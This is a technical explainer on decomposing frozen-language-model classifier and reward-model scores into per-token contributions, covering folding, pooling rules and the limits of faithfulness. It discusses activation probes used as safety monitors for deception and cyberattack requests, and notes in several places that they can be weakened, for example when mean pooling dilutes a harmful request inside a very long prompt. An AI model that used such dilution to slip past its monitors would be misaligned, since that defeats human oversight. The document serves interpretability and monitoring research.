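# Explaining frozen language-model classifiers with a linear head: exact per-token contributions and their limits

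## Frozen language models, linear heads and additive explanations

A language model trained to predict text can also be used to build a classifier. The method that needs the least compute leaves the model unchanged. A developer runs a text through the model, averages the vectors it computes, and fits a weighted sum that turns the average into a score. The score might estimate how likely the text is to be a request for help with a cyberattack, or how good an answer is. A model that scores answers is called a reward model because developers use its scores as the reward when they train other models. Averaging and the weighted sum are both linear, so the score splits exactly into one number per token (a word or part of a word). These numbers appeal to anyone who has to explain a classifier's decision, but they are easy to misread, and understanding why requires following every step from text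 to score.

### From text to score

Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on training language models, explains that a language model assigns probabilities to text and predicts the next token from those before it. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

The model looks up a vector for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3). Each layer adds two terms to the vector at every position. The first comes from attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from several positions, with weights that depend on the vectors at those positions. The second comes from a small neural network that works on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between positions. In the models discussed here, attention at each position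 uses only that position and earlier ones, so the vector at position 5 depends only on tokens 1 to 5.

The hidden state $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$ in a given layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama it has 4,096 coordinates. It represents more than the token at that position. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that each hidden state also contains information from the preceding tokens, in compressed and filtered form.

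To generate text, a language model uses a matrix to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a language model as two parts, a backbone that produces the hidden state and this "unembedding" matrix. A classifier keeps the backbone and replaces the matrix with a much smaller head.

Texts vary in length, so a text of $T$ tokens has to become a single vector first. The rule for doing this is the pooling rule. Mean pooling averages the hidden states; last-token pooling keeps $h_T$ and discards the rest. A linear head, also called a linear probe, then multiplies each coordinate of the pooled vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$, the intercept. With weights $w$ and mean pooling the score is

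$$s = w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot h_t + b.$$

The two sides describe different procedures that give the same number. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues average the vectors and then apply the head. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) instead describe mean pooling as scoring every token and then averaging the scores, and this second procedure yields an explanation because it gives each token its own score.

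In an invented example, the text "Send the exploit now" has one token per word and token scores $w\cdot h_t$ of 0.4, −0.2, 3.0 and 0.8. Their mean is 1.0, so with an intercept of −0.5 the text scores 0.5. Dividing each token score by four gives contributions of 0.1, −0.05, 0.75 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0, the score minus the intercept.

A classifier usually reports a probability, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ computes from the score. A score of 0.5 becomes a probability of about 0.62. With more than two classes, there is one head per class, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Both functions are nonlinear, so the contributions add up to the score rather than the probability, and a contribution of 0.75 does not mean a change of 75 percentage points.

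### Fitting the head

When each training text carries a yes-or-no label, the usual method is logistic regression. It picks the weights and intercept that make the observed labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out the quantity to minimise for heads on the last-token hidden states of unmodified models. With $z_i$ for the pooled vector of text $i$, $y_i$ for its label (1 or 0) and $p_i = \sigma(w\cdot z_i + b)$, it is

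$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Mean pooling changes only what goes into $z_i$. During fitting, each text moves $w$ along $z_i$ by an amount proportional to $y_i - p_i$, so confident mistakes have much more effect than texts the head already gets right. The penalty is needed because hidden states have thousands of coordinates. With fewer labelled texts than coordinates, some $w$ will almost always separate the training set perfectly, and without a penalty the weights would keep growing without limit.

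Bajwa and Poesio also standardise the hidden states before fitting, shifting and rescaling each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance. They compare logistic regression with a rule that needs no optimisation, which sets $w$ to the mean vector of the positive examples minus the mean vector of the negative ones. Both methods produce a linear head, and the split is calculated the same way however the weights were obtained.

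Reward models typically learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) calls the most popular choice for this job, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that the chosen answer $c$ beats the rejected answer $r'$ to $\sigma(r_c - r_{r'})$. Fitting minimises

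$$-\log\sigma(r_c - r_{r'})$$

averaged over the pairs. The loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and it approaches zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead.

With a linear head on frozen vectors, this is logistic regression again. The intercept cancels, so the difference in scores is $w\cdot(z_c - z_{r'})$, and the head learns to classify differences between pooled vectors. More generally, Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

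### Why leave the model frozen

Training only the head takes little compute. A frozen model produces the same hidden states for a text every time, so a developer can run each text once, store one pooled vector, and fit the head without running the large model again. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) timed both approaches for reward models, using 10,000 training samples and 4,000 for evaluation. Small heads on stored vectors from a frozen Gemma 2B, with 2,048 numbers per response, took 8 to 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B took 4,755 seconds on a graphics card, even with a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

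The heads tested were decision-tree ensembles and small neural networks, so the timings also apply to linear heads, but the accuracy figures may not. The frozen approach did about as well as fine-tuning on harmlessness data. On helpfulness data it did worse than the fine-tuned Gemma, whose lead grew with more and better annotations. When annotations were scarce or very noisy, as they are in many cases where people want a classifier, the frozen approach did as well or better.

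The classifier needs even less additional computation when it monitors a model that is already answering users, because that model computes the hidden states anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used this saving to flag conversations in which a model's answer could do serious real-world harm. They read layer 31 of a frozen Llama-3.3-70B and tried six pooling rules. A learned weighted average did best, and the plain mean came close. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, with roughly a millionth of the computation, and as few as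 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved them markedly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that needs more computation.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) tests probes that read a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. One baseline, a mean-pooled linear head trained on short prompts, missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. The selected design passes each hidden state through a small non-linear network, takes weighted averages within short windows and keeps the highest. Anthropic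 also has a probe in production, a linear one that scores exchanges token by token as they unfold. According to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges, and the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

The best-known deployments are related to the averaged linear head, but only some use the same arithmetic. Research systems match it more closely. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) detects unsafe responses by fitting a linear classifier to the standardised mean of the layer-48 hidden states of a frozen Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio do the same with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and they show the token scores as heatmaps over the text. They average only selected tokens. For deception, they use those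 in the assistant's reply, because the system prompt states the label.

### What most reward models do instead

Production reward models mostly fit only part of the description. They have a linear head, but the default architecture in Lambert's book feeds it the hidden state of the last non-padding token, and developers normally train the backbone along with the head. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for cultural propriety, is typical in that it fully fine-tunes both parts and reads the last non-padding token. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, trains it on preference pairs and reads the token that ends the response. Freezing the backbone is not enough to fit the description. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) uses a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, but it reads only the last token and its head is a small non-linear network.

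Fine-tuning does not affect the split, since the equation above holds for whatever hidden states the backbone produces. Reading only the last token also leaves the equation true, but makes it useless for showing which parts of the text mattered, because the whole score then belongs to one position, often an end marker. With a non-linear head, the equation no longer holds. Some reward models also average token scores. Lambert describes a variant that takes the mean of per-token scores before applying the sigmoid, and *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) mentions a system, OREAL, that trains token scores so that their average matches the final reward. Neither requires a frozen backbone, but in both the reward has one term per token.

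### Exact and faithful

An additive explanation breaks a score into one number for each part of the input, such as the four contributions to "Send the exploit now". It is exact if these numbers and the intercept add up to the score. For a mean-pooled linear head, this follows from the algebra and needs no experiment.

A single score can be split exactly in many ways, so exactness alone does not show that a split is sensible. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) splits the difference between a linear probe's scores for two matched transcripts into 2,560 terms, one per coordinate of the hidden state, which sum to the difference by construction. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, splits a reward exactly by network component, with one term for each attention step and each small network in the stack. A split that gives the entire score to the first word and zero to all the others is also exact.

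People usually want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the network. For conversations in which a model's safeguards fail, *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) states that removing the evidence an explanation ranks highly should weaken the unsafe behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues give a small example of such a test. Their probe with learned weighted averaging classed a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the classification flipped. An explanation that had attributed most of the score to that word would have passed this test.

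The invented example shows how one property can hold without the other. The contribution of "exploit" is 0.75. If the word is deleted and the other three token scores stay the same, the overall score falls by 0.67 rather than 0.75, because the average is taken over three tokens instead of four. But the other token scores may change, because the model has to process the shorter text afresh. The word "now" comes after "exploit", so attention may have carried information from "exploit" into its hidden state. If deleting "exploit" lowers the token score of "now" from 0.8 to −0.1, the overall score falls by 0.97. The split of the original score was exact, but part of the effect of "exploit" was counted in the contribution of "now".

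Replacing $h_t$ with zeros just before the averaging, while keeping $T$ fixed, lowers the score by exactly the contribution of token $t$. But most users want to know from a heatmap which words made the difference, and dozens of layers of attention lie between the words and the averaged vectors. Nadaf's results give reason to doubt that exact contributions also predict the effect of changing the text. In two reward models, the exact shares of the components failed to predict what happened when he intervened on those components. Neither was a frozen pretrained model, and both read the last token. His shares also belong to parts of the network rather than to tokens, so the finding does not settle how well exact token contributions predict the effect of changing the text.

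## Folding the head into a single vector

The invented example above multiplied each hidden state directly by the head's weights, but real classifiers often process the pooled vector first. Many standardise it, and some also project it onto fewer coordinates. The saved weights then apply to the processed vector, so multiplying them by raw hidden states gives wrong token scores. To get the right weights, we work backwards from the head, absorbing one linear step at a time, until only a folded vector $u$ and an intercept $b$ remain. These apply to hidden states exactly as the model produces them.

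### One rule for every linear step

Suppose the head computes $v\cdot x + k$, and the step just before it turns its own input $x$ into $Ax + q$, where $A$ is a matrix and $q$ a constant vector. Then

$$v\cdot(Ax+q)+k = (A^{\top}v)\cdot x + (k+v\cdot q).$$

The right-hand side is again a weight vector times the input, plus a constant, so it can serve as the new head. Repeating the rule removes each earlier step in turn, until the head's input is the pooled vector.

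Standardisation subtracts a mean $\mu_j$ from coordinate $j$ and divides by a spread $\sigma_j$, both measured on the training set. Here $A$ has $1/\sigma_j$ on its diagonal and $q$ is $-\mu/\sigma$, so

$$u = v/\sigma, \qquad b = k - u\cdot\mu,$$

where the division goes coordinate by coordinate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, write out this pair of equations for probes that predict, before a frozen language model starts its answer, whether the answer will be false. Their probes read part of the attention output at the last token of the prompt, so they do no averaging over the text, but the algebra is the same for any vector.

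Without standardisation, a coordinate that barely varies needs a large weight to have any influence. The fit penalises large weights, so it favours high-variance coordinates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives this reason for standardising hidden states of 2,560 coordinates before logistic regression. Its procedure saves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to disk with each probe and applies them again whenever someone extracts the weight vector for another use.

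Forgetting $\sigma$ changes which tokens stand out in a heatmap. Forgetting $\mu$ is harder to notice, because it shifts every text's score by the same amount, $u\cdot\mu$, without changing their ranking. Probes are usually measured by AUROC, which depends only on that ranking. It is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Bajwa and Poesio fit their logistic regressions without an intercept, so $k = 0$, but the folded score still has an intercept, $b = -u\cdot\mu$.

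The choice of vectors used to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also affects the size of the token scores. *When Do Model Internals Help?* standardises the pooled vectors, but the formula in its appendix multiplies a weight vector by the plain average of the hidden states. The two descriptions agree only if that weight vector is the folded one. The fold works whichever vectors the statistics came from, because averaging and then standardising gives the same result as standardising every token with the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and then averaging. But averages over hundreds of tokens vary much less than single tokens do, so a $\sigma$ computed from pooled vectors is small, and dividing by it makes the token scores large. Token scores of 20 or −20 are therefore no cause for concern in a text that scores 1.

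If a matrix $P$ projects the full vector to fewer coordinates, the rule gives $u = P^{\top}v$, or $u = (P^{\top}v)/\sigma$ if standardisation comes before the projection. Two linear layers with no activation function between them multiply into one matrix, and their constants combine into one. Dropout, which zeroes random coordinates during training, is off when the classifier runs, so it needs no folding.

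Several linear heads can be averaged into a single linear head if each one is folded first. Guo and colleagues average probes fit to three random resamples of the training data, each with its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Averaging the saved weights before folding would mix vectors in different units. A head that uses several layers needs one vector per layer, and the token score is the sum of the products over those layers.

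### More than one class

A classifier with two outputs has two weight vectors, $u_0$ and $u_1$. Its softmax probability for class 1 equals the sigmoid of the class 1 score minus the class 0 score, so the single vector to use is $u_1 - u_0$, with intercept $b_1 - b_0$. Explaining the class 1 score alone would mislead, because a token can add 3 to both scores and favour neither class. Adding the same vector to both $u_1$ and $u_0$ leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change every token's contribution to the separate scores.

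With more than two classes, $s_A - s_B$ is still exactly the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the difference between their weight vectors can be used to explain the classifier's preference between A and B. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses the same difference to compare two candidate next tokens from a single hidden state. It also allows any weighted combination of the vectors, but calls it a "contrast" only if the coefficients sum to zero. For example, coefficients of 1, −½ and −½ compare one class with the average of two others.

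### From one vector to one number per token

Once $u$ and $b$ are known, $u$ moves inside the average just as $w$ did earlier, which gives

$$s = b+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{a_t}{T}, \qquad a_t = u\cdot h_t.$$

Computer vision used this step long before anyone applied it to language models. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) took image classifiers that average a grid of vectors over all locations and then apply a linear layer. It applied the layer's weights at each location instead, producing a heatmap of the regions that contribute to a class score, called a "class activation map". *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) explains that applying the weights before or after averaging gives the same score because multiplication distributes over the sum. The 2015 paper omits the division and sums over locations, which is harmless when every image has the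 same grid. The $1/T$ is needed here because texts differ in length.

Take a film review of three words, "sharp", "witty" and "mess", and a classifier for positive reviews. Each word is one token, and each hidden state has two coordinates. Let $\mu = (1, 1)$, $\sigma = (2, 1)$, $v = (4, -1)$ and $k = 0.5$.

The classifier itself first averages the states, which gives $(2, 2)$. Standardising this average gives $(0.5, 1)$, the head gives $4\times 0.5 - 1\times 1 = 1$, and adding $k$ makes the score 1.5.

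Folding gives $u = (4/2, -1/1) = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5 - (2\times 1 - 1\times 1) = -0.5$. The rest is one multiplication per word:

| | Hidden state | Token score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | (2, 0) | 4 | 1.33 |
| witty | (4, 1) | 7 | 2.33 |
| mess | (0, 5) | −5 | −1.67 |
| intercept | | | −0.5 |
| **score** | | | **1.5** |

Skipping the fold and applying $v$ to the raw states would give token scores of 8, 15 and −5. "Mess" would look much weaker than "sharp", even though "mess" counts for more.

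The extra computation is negligible. *When Do Model Internals Help?* estimates about 2.27 million operations for its mean probe on an interaction of 442 tokens, and 4.53 million for a probe that scores every token before combining the scores. The smaller of its two text monitors needs about 3.4 trillion. Storage is more likely to be a problem. A developer who kept only one pooled vector per text cannot recover the token scores without running the language model again. If $u$ has already been computed, that second run only has to store one number per token.

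### Padding, special tokens and punctuation

The sum must run over exactly the tokens that the classifier averaged, and $T$ must be the number of those tokens. Most practical mistakes are likely to come from getting one of these wrong.

Padding is filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. It belongs in neither the sum nor $T$. If the average includes padding, a text's score depends on the length of the longest text in its batch.

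The average can include or exclude special tokens, such as the markers that chat models wrap around each message to show who is speaking and where a turn ends. Bajwa and Poesio found that these markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example for their high-stakes probe. They excluded the markers from the average because they were identical in both classes and diluted the signal. For the same token scores, including them would multiply the contribution of every other token by about 0.47. *When Do Model Internals Help?* averages over all tokens of the prompt and the response, up to a limit of 1,536. Tokens beyond such a limit contribute nothing, and a heatmap should show them as excluded rather than neutral.

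If the classifier averages over the markers, the explanation should include them, because otherwise the visible contributions would not add up to the total. A marker's token score can be large, since its hidden state can contain information from the words before it. The display can combine all the markers into a single entry, such as "template". Punctuation normally stays in the average, so its contributions should also be included, either on their own or added to those of the preceding word.

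A related problem affects reward models that average over the prompt and answer together. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, the intercept cancels from the difference between their rewards, but the prompt's contribution does not fully cancel if the answers differ in length. The prompt's tokens have the same scores in both cases, because later tokens cannot affect earlier hidden states, but the sum of those scores is divided by a different number of tokens.

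### Merging pieces into words

Tokenisers split rarer words into pieces, but a reader wants one number per word. Adding the pieces' contributions is the right way to get it, because this leaves the total unchanged. If we average the contributions or show only the largest, the word scores no longer add up to that total.

Adding the contributions of a word's pieces can give a word a larger total because it is split into more pieces. In a text of ten tokens, a surname in four pieces with a token score of 1 each contributes 0.4, while a common word in one piece with a token score of 3 contributes 0.3. The surname's total is correct because the classifier averages over tokens, and the surname takes up four of them. Showing the number of pieces next to the total helps a reader of the heatmap see where it comes from. The safest way to match pieces with words is to use the character positions that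 most tokenisers can return, because many tokens include the space before a word and some contain only part of a character.

### Steps that do not fold

The derivation fails if there is a nonlinear layer between the pooled vector and the score, because no single $u$ reproduces the score for all texts. Heads usually have a hidden layer.

Normalisation after pooling is easier to overlook. Many pipelines for text embeddings divide the pooled vector by its length before anything else happens. Layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, is a little more complicated. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) breaks it into four steps: it subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned weight per coordinate and adds a learned constant. All of this folds except the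 division. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) comes to the same result for the layers inside a language model, where one input-dependent factor per position is left over after folding. Neither paper deals with classifiers, but the algebra carries over. With $z$ for the pooled vector, $\rho(z)$ for the standard deviation of its coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned weights and constants, the score is

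$$s = \frac{1}{\rho(z)}\,u'\cdot z + v\cdot\beta + k,$$

where $u'$ is the product of $\gamma$ and $v$, coordinate by coordinate, minus the average of its own coordinates. RMSNorm, a variant that many recent models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead.

The divisor depends on the whole text. If it is fixed at its value for a given text, the contributions $u'\cdot h_t/(\rho(z)\,T)$ add up exactly. Their ranking within that text is also reliable, because all the tokens share the same positive divisor. The contributions no longer hold if the text changes, because the divisor can change with it.

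Suppose the film review's classifier divides the pooled vector by its length and then applies the weights $(2, -1)$ and the intercept −0.5. The pooled vector $(2, 2)$ has length 2.83, so the score is $2/2.83 - 0.5 = 0.21$, and the contribution of "mess" is $-1.67/2.83 = -0.59$. Replacing the hidden state of "mess" with zeros, while keeping $T$ at 3, raises the score by 1.10 rather than 0.59, because the pooled vector becomes $(2, 0.33)$ and its length drops to 2.03.

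If the model normalises the hidden states before pooling, the normalised vectors can replace $h_t$ in the formulas, because each position's divisor depends only on that position's vector. McKenzie and colleagues read vectors from before the layer normalisation, and other probes read them afterwards. The split is exact for either choice, as long as the explanation uses the same vectors as the head. Even a nonlinear network that processes each hidden state separately before a plain average gives one number per token, but those numbers no longer come from a single vector $u$.

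### Why contributions add up in logits

For a classifier fitted by logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so each contribution added to the score multiplies the odds. In the film review, the intercept alone gives odds of 0.61. "Sharp" multiplies them by 3.8, "witty" by 10.3 and "mess" by 0.19. The final odds are 4.48, or a probability of 0.82.

The probability cannot be split this way, because the effect of a contribution depends on the score before it is added. If "mess" is the first word added to the intercept, the probability falls from 0.38 to 0.10, a drop of 0.27 before rounding. If it is added after the other two words, the probability falls from 0.96 to 0.82, a drop of 0.14. It subtracts 1.67 from the score in both cases. (Both calculations add terms to the sum and keep the hidden states fixed, whereas editing the text could change them.)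 Measuring each word's effect when it is added last does not give a valid split either, because the three effects add up to 0.65, while the words together raise the probability by 0.44.

A display can still show the final probability beside the contributions. But some linear heads don't produce log-odds. One made from the difference between two class means gives scores in arbitrary units, and Bajwa and Poesio point out that these scores are not centred on zero. If the system raises an alarm above a threshold $\tau$, subtracting $\tau$ from the intercept moves the decision threshold to zero.

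Guo and colleagues also recalibrate their averaged score by fitting a second logistic regression to it, which multiplies the score by a slope and adds a constant before the sigmoid. This step is linear too, so the slope multiplies $u$ and $b$, and the constant is added to the intercept.

### Code and a numerical check

The procedure fits in a few lines of code. `steps` lists the linear steps in the order the classifier applies them, and each entry holds one step's matrix `A` and constant `q`.

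```
# fold, starting from the step nearest the head
u, b = v, k
for A, q in reversed(steps):
    b = b + dot(u, q)            # uses u before the next line changes it
    u = transpose(A) @ u

# split the score of one text
H     = hidden_states(text)      # one row per token, same layer as the head
keep  = pooled_positions(text)   # same tokens as the classifier averages
contr = (H[keep] @ u) / len(keep)

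assert close(sum(contr) + b, classifier_score(text))

# merge pieces into words
for word in words(text):
    total[word] = sum of contr over the pieces of word
```

The important line is the `assert`, which compares the sum of the parts and the intercept with the original classifier's output before any sigmoid. It should run on a few hundred texts of different lengths. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two numbers should agree to several digits. If the model runs at 8 or 16 bits, rounding alone can cause larger gaps, especially when $u\cdot\mu$ is large and most of it cancels, so both numbers should be computed from the same stored hidden states.

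When the check fails, the pattern of errors usually indicates the cause. If the two sides differ by the same amount for every text, a constant is missing, typically $u\cdot\mu$. If the difference changes when the same text runs in a different batch, the average includes padding. If the ratio between the two sides, excluding the intercept, varies from text to text, that suggests normalisation after pooling.

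Checking the sum never detects a misalignment between words and contributions. If the two lists are off by one position, which can happen when the tokeniser adds a marker at the start of a text, the sum is still correct but every contribution is assigned to the wrong word. It is worth inspecting the contributions for a short text with one obviously decisive word to catch this error.

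## How the pooling rule shapes each token's contribution

The folded vector turns each hidden state into a token score $a_t$, and so far the classifier has averaged these scores. Many classifiers combine them in other ways, which changes how much each token appears to matter. The common rules all fit one formula,

$$s = b+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t a_t, \qquad c_t=\lambda_t a_t,$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the weight of position $t$. (Covariance pooling, which averages products of coordinates, needs a different kind of head.) The contributions and the intercept always add up to the score, so the split is exact under every rule. But the weights can depend on the length of the text or on the other tokens in it, and then a contribution may be a poor guide to what happens when the text changes.

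The table below applies seven pooling rules to the film review, whose words have token scores of 4, 7 and −5. The intercept is −0.5. The rolling means use a window of $W=2$ tokens, and the softmax uses a temperature of $\phi=5$. The attention vector $g$ is invented and gives "mess" twice the weight of each of the other words.

| Rule | Weight $\lambda_t$ | sharp | witty | mess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
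| Sum | $1$ | 4 | 7 | −5 | 5.5 |
| Mean | $1/T$ | 1.33 | 2.33 | −1.67 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | 1 for the highest token score, otherwise 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | $1/W$ in the window with the highest mean, otherwise 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Softmax | $e^{a_t/\phi}\big/\sum_j e^{a_j/\phi}$ | 1.34 | 4.27 | −0.28 | 4.83 |
| Learned attention | $e^{g\cdot h_t}\big/\sum_j e^{g\cdot h_j}$ | 1 | 1.75 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
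| Last token | 1 for position $T$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5.5 |

Depending on the pooling rule, the same token scores produce anything from a very negative classification of a review to a very positive one. In practice, a developer fits a new head for each rule, so the token scores would change too, and the classifiers would probably disagree much less.

### Removing a token from a sum or an average

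Under sum pooling, removing a token or group of tokens while keeping the other hidden states fixed changes the score by exactly the total contribution of what was removed. The disadvantage is that scores grow with length. If a text doubles in length and its mean token score stays the same, the sum doubles but the intercept does not change.

The mean avoids this, but its contributions are harder to interpret. Removing token $t$ takes $a_t$ out of the sum and also reduces the number of tokens from $T$ to $T-1$. With $m$ for the mean token score of the full text, the score before removal minus the score afterwards is

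$$m-\frac{Tm-a_t}{T-1}=\frac{a_t-m}{T-1}.$$

This removal effect depends on the difference between the token's score and the average score, whereas the contribution $a_t/T$ depends on the score itself.

Suppose the review ends with a fourth word, "film", whose token score is 1. The mean token score falls from 2 to 1.75, and the classifier's score falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

| | Token score | Contribution | Removal effect |
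|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| witty | 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| mess | −5 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| film | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| **total** | 7 | 1.75 | 0 |

The contribution of "film" is +0.25, so a heatmap would colour it as mildly positive. Yet deleting it raises the score by 0.25, to 1.5. A word with a token score of 0 in its place would contribute 0, but adding it would lower the score from 1.5 to 1.0.

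This reversal affects every token whose score lies between 0 and $m$. In a text that the classifier scores very highly, many faintly positive words may therefore be lowering the score. The problem persists in longer texts, because the contribution and the removal effect both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$. A heatmap still ranks the tokens correctly, because both measures put them in the same order. A developer who wants the colours to match the effect of removal can plot $(a_t-m)/(T-1)$ instead, but these values always sum to zero, so they do not explain the score itself.

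The formula assumes that the other hidden states stay the same. If the model runs again, this assumption is guaranteed to hold only for the last token, because no earlier hidden state depends on it.

Removal effects also don't add up across words. For a group of $k$ tokens with mean score $m_S$, the effect is

$$\frac{k\,(m_S-m)}{T-k}.$$

In the original three-word review, removing "sharp" alone lowers the score by 1, and removing "witty" alone lowers it by 2.5. Removing both lowers it by 7, because only "mess" is left. This comes from dividing by a different number of tokens, not from the language model, since the hidden states are fixed throughout.

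### Length and shared prompts

Neutral words can change a decision even though their own contributions are 0. If someone appends nine words with token scores of 0 to the three-word review, its mean token score falls from 2 to 0.5, and adding the intercept of −0.5 gives a score of 0. A tenth such word makes the classification negative. The contributions of "sharp" and "witty" in the heatmap are then less than a quarter of their original size, while the intercept is unchanged. A heatmap without the intercept would show a mostly positive text that the classifier calls negative.

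The effect is much larger in long documents. To test their probes for cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories. The benign prompts they built in a similar way average more than 900,000 tokens. A 50-token request whose tokens each score 20 contributes 10 to the score of a 100-token prompt, which would normally be enough to decide the classification, but only about 0.001 to the score of a 900,000-token prompt.

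Length also matters when a reward model averages over prompt and answer together, since a shared prompt then does not fully cancel from the comparison of two answers. If the prompt has $P$ tokens with a mean token score of $p$, and the answers have $n_A$ and $n_B$ tokens, the prompt's part of the difference in reward is

$$P\,p\left(\frac{1}{P+n_A}-\frac{1}{P+n_B}\right).$$

This is zero only if the answers are equally long or $p$ is zero.

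Suppose a 10-token prompt has two answers, A with 10 tokens and B with 30, and every answer token scores 3. If each prompt token scores 2, the rewards before the intercept are 2.5 for A and 2.75 for B, so B wins. If each prompt token scores 4, the rewards are 3.5 and 3.25, so A wins. The answers and their token scores are the same in both cases. The longer answer gives the prompt less weight, which raises its reward relative to the shorter answer's when the prompt tokens score below the answer tokens and lowers it when they score above.

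Averaging over the answer alone or summing over both the prompt and the answer removes this problem. The prompt can still affect the comparison through the answer's hidden states, but its own token scores no longer do.

### Selecting some of the tokens

Maximum pooling uses $s=b+\max_t a_t$, so the highest-scoring token gets the entire contribution. In the film review, that token is "witty", with a score of 7. Removing it lowers the review's score by only 3, because "sharp" then becomes the maximum with 4. Removing the top token always lowers the score by its lead over the runner-up, and removing any other token changes nothing. If two words both score 7, the rule has to assign the whole contribution to one of them, even though removing either one alone would leave the score unchanged. A word with a zero in this heatmap can therefore still have a high token score.

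The maximum can also be taken separately for each coordinate of the hidden states, before the head. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) includes this version among its pooling rules for frozen models. The score still splits exactly if each coordinate's term goes to the token that supplied the maximum. In the film review, the highest first coordinate is 4, from "witty", and the highest second coordinate is 5, from "mess". With the folded vector $(2,-1)$, "witty" contributes 8 and "mess" contributes −5. "Witty" contributes more than its token score of 7 because its second coordinate, which would have subtracted 1, is not the maximum and so isn't counted. Standardisation still folds under this rule, since subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number does not change which token has the maximum, but a projection that mixes coordinates cannot be moved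 across the maximum.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It averages the token scores in every run of $W$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$s=b+\max_i\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=i}^{i+W-1}a_t.$$

McKenzie and colleagues use windows of 40 tokens, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* uses 16. Each token in the highest-scoring window contributes $a_t/W$, and the rest contribute nothing, so a harmful sentence keeps its weight however long the document is. Removing a token brings a neighbour into the window or makes a different window score highest. In the film review, "witty" contributes 3.5, but removing it leaves only one window, which contains "sharp" and "mess", and the score falls by 6.

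Kramár and colleagues also test an older variant, proposed by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, that keeps a running average. At each position it adds half the current token score to half the previous average, and the final score is the highest average reached. The token at the peak has weight ½, the one before it ¼, then ⅛, and so on, while tokens after the peak have no weight. The per-token contributions are still exact, but the end of a suspicious passage always gets the most weight.

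On longer texts, both of these rules, like the maximum, have the opposite weakness to the mean. Once the text fills a window, adding tokens at the end can raise the highest value but never lower it, so a long harmless text has more chances to produce a false alarm.

Last-token pooling always selects the final token, so the score is $s=b+a_T$. With hidden states fixed, removing an earlier token doesn't change the score, even though the earlier words helped determine $h_T$.

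### Weighting the tokens

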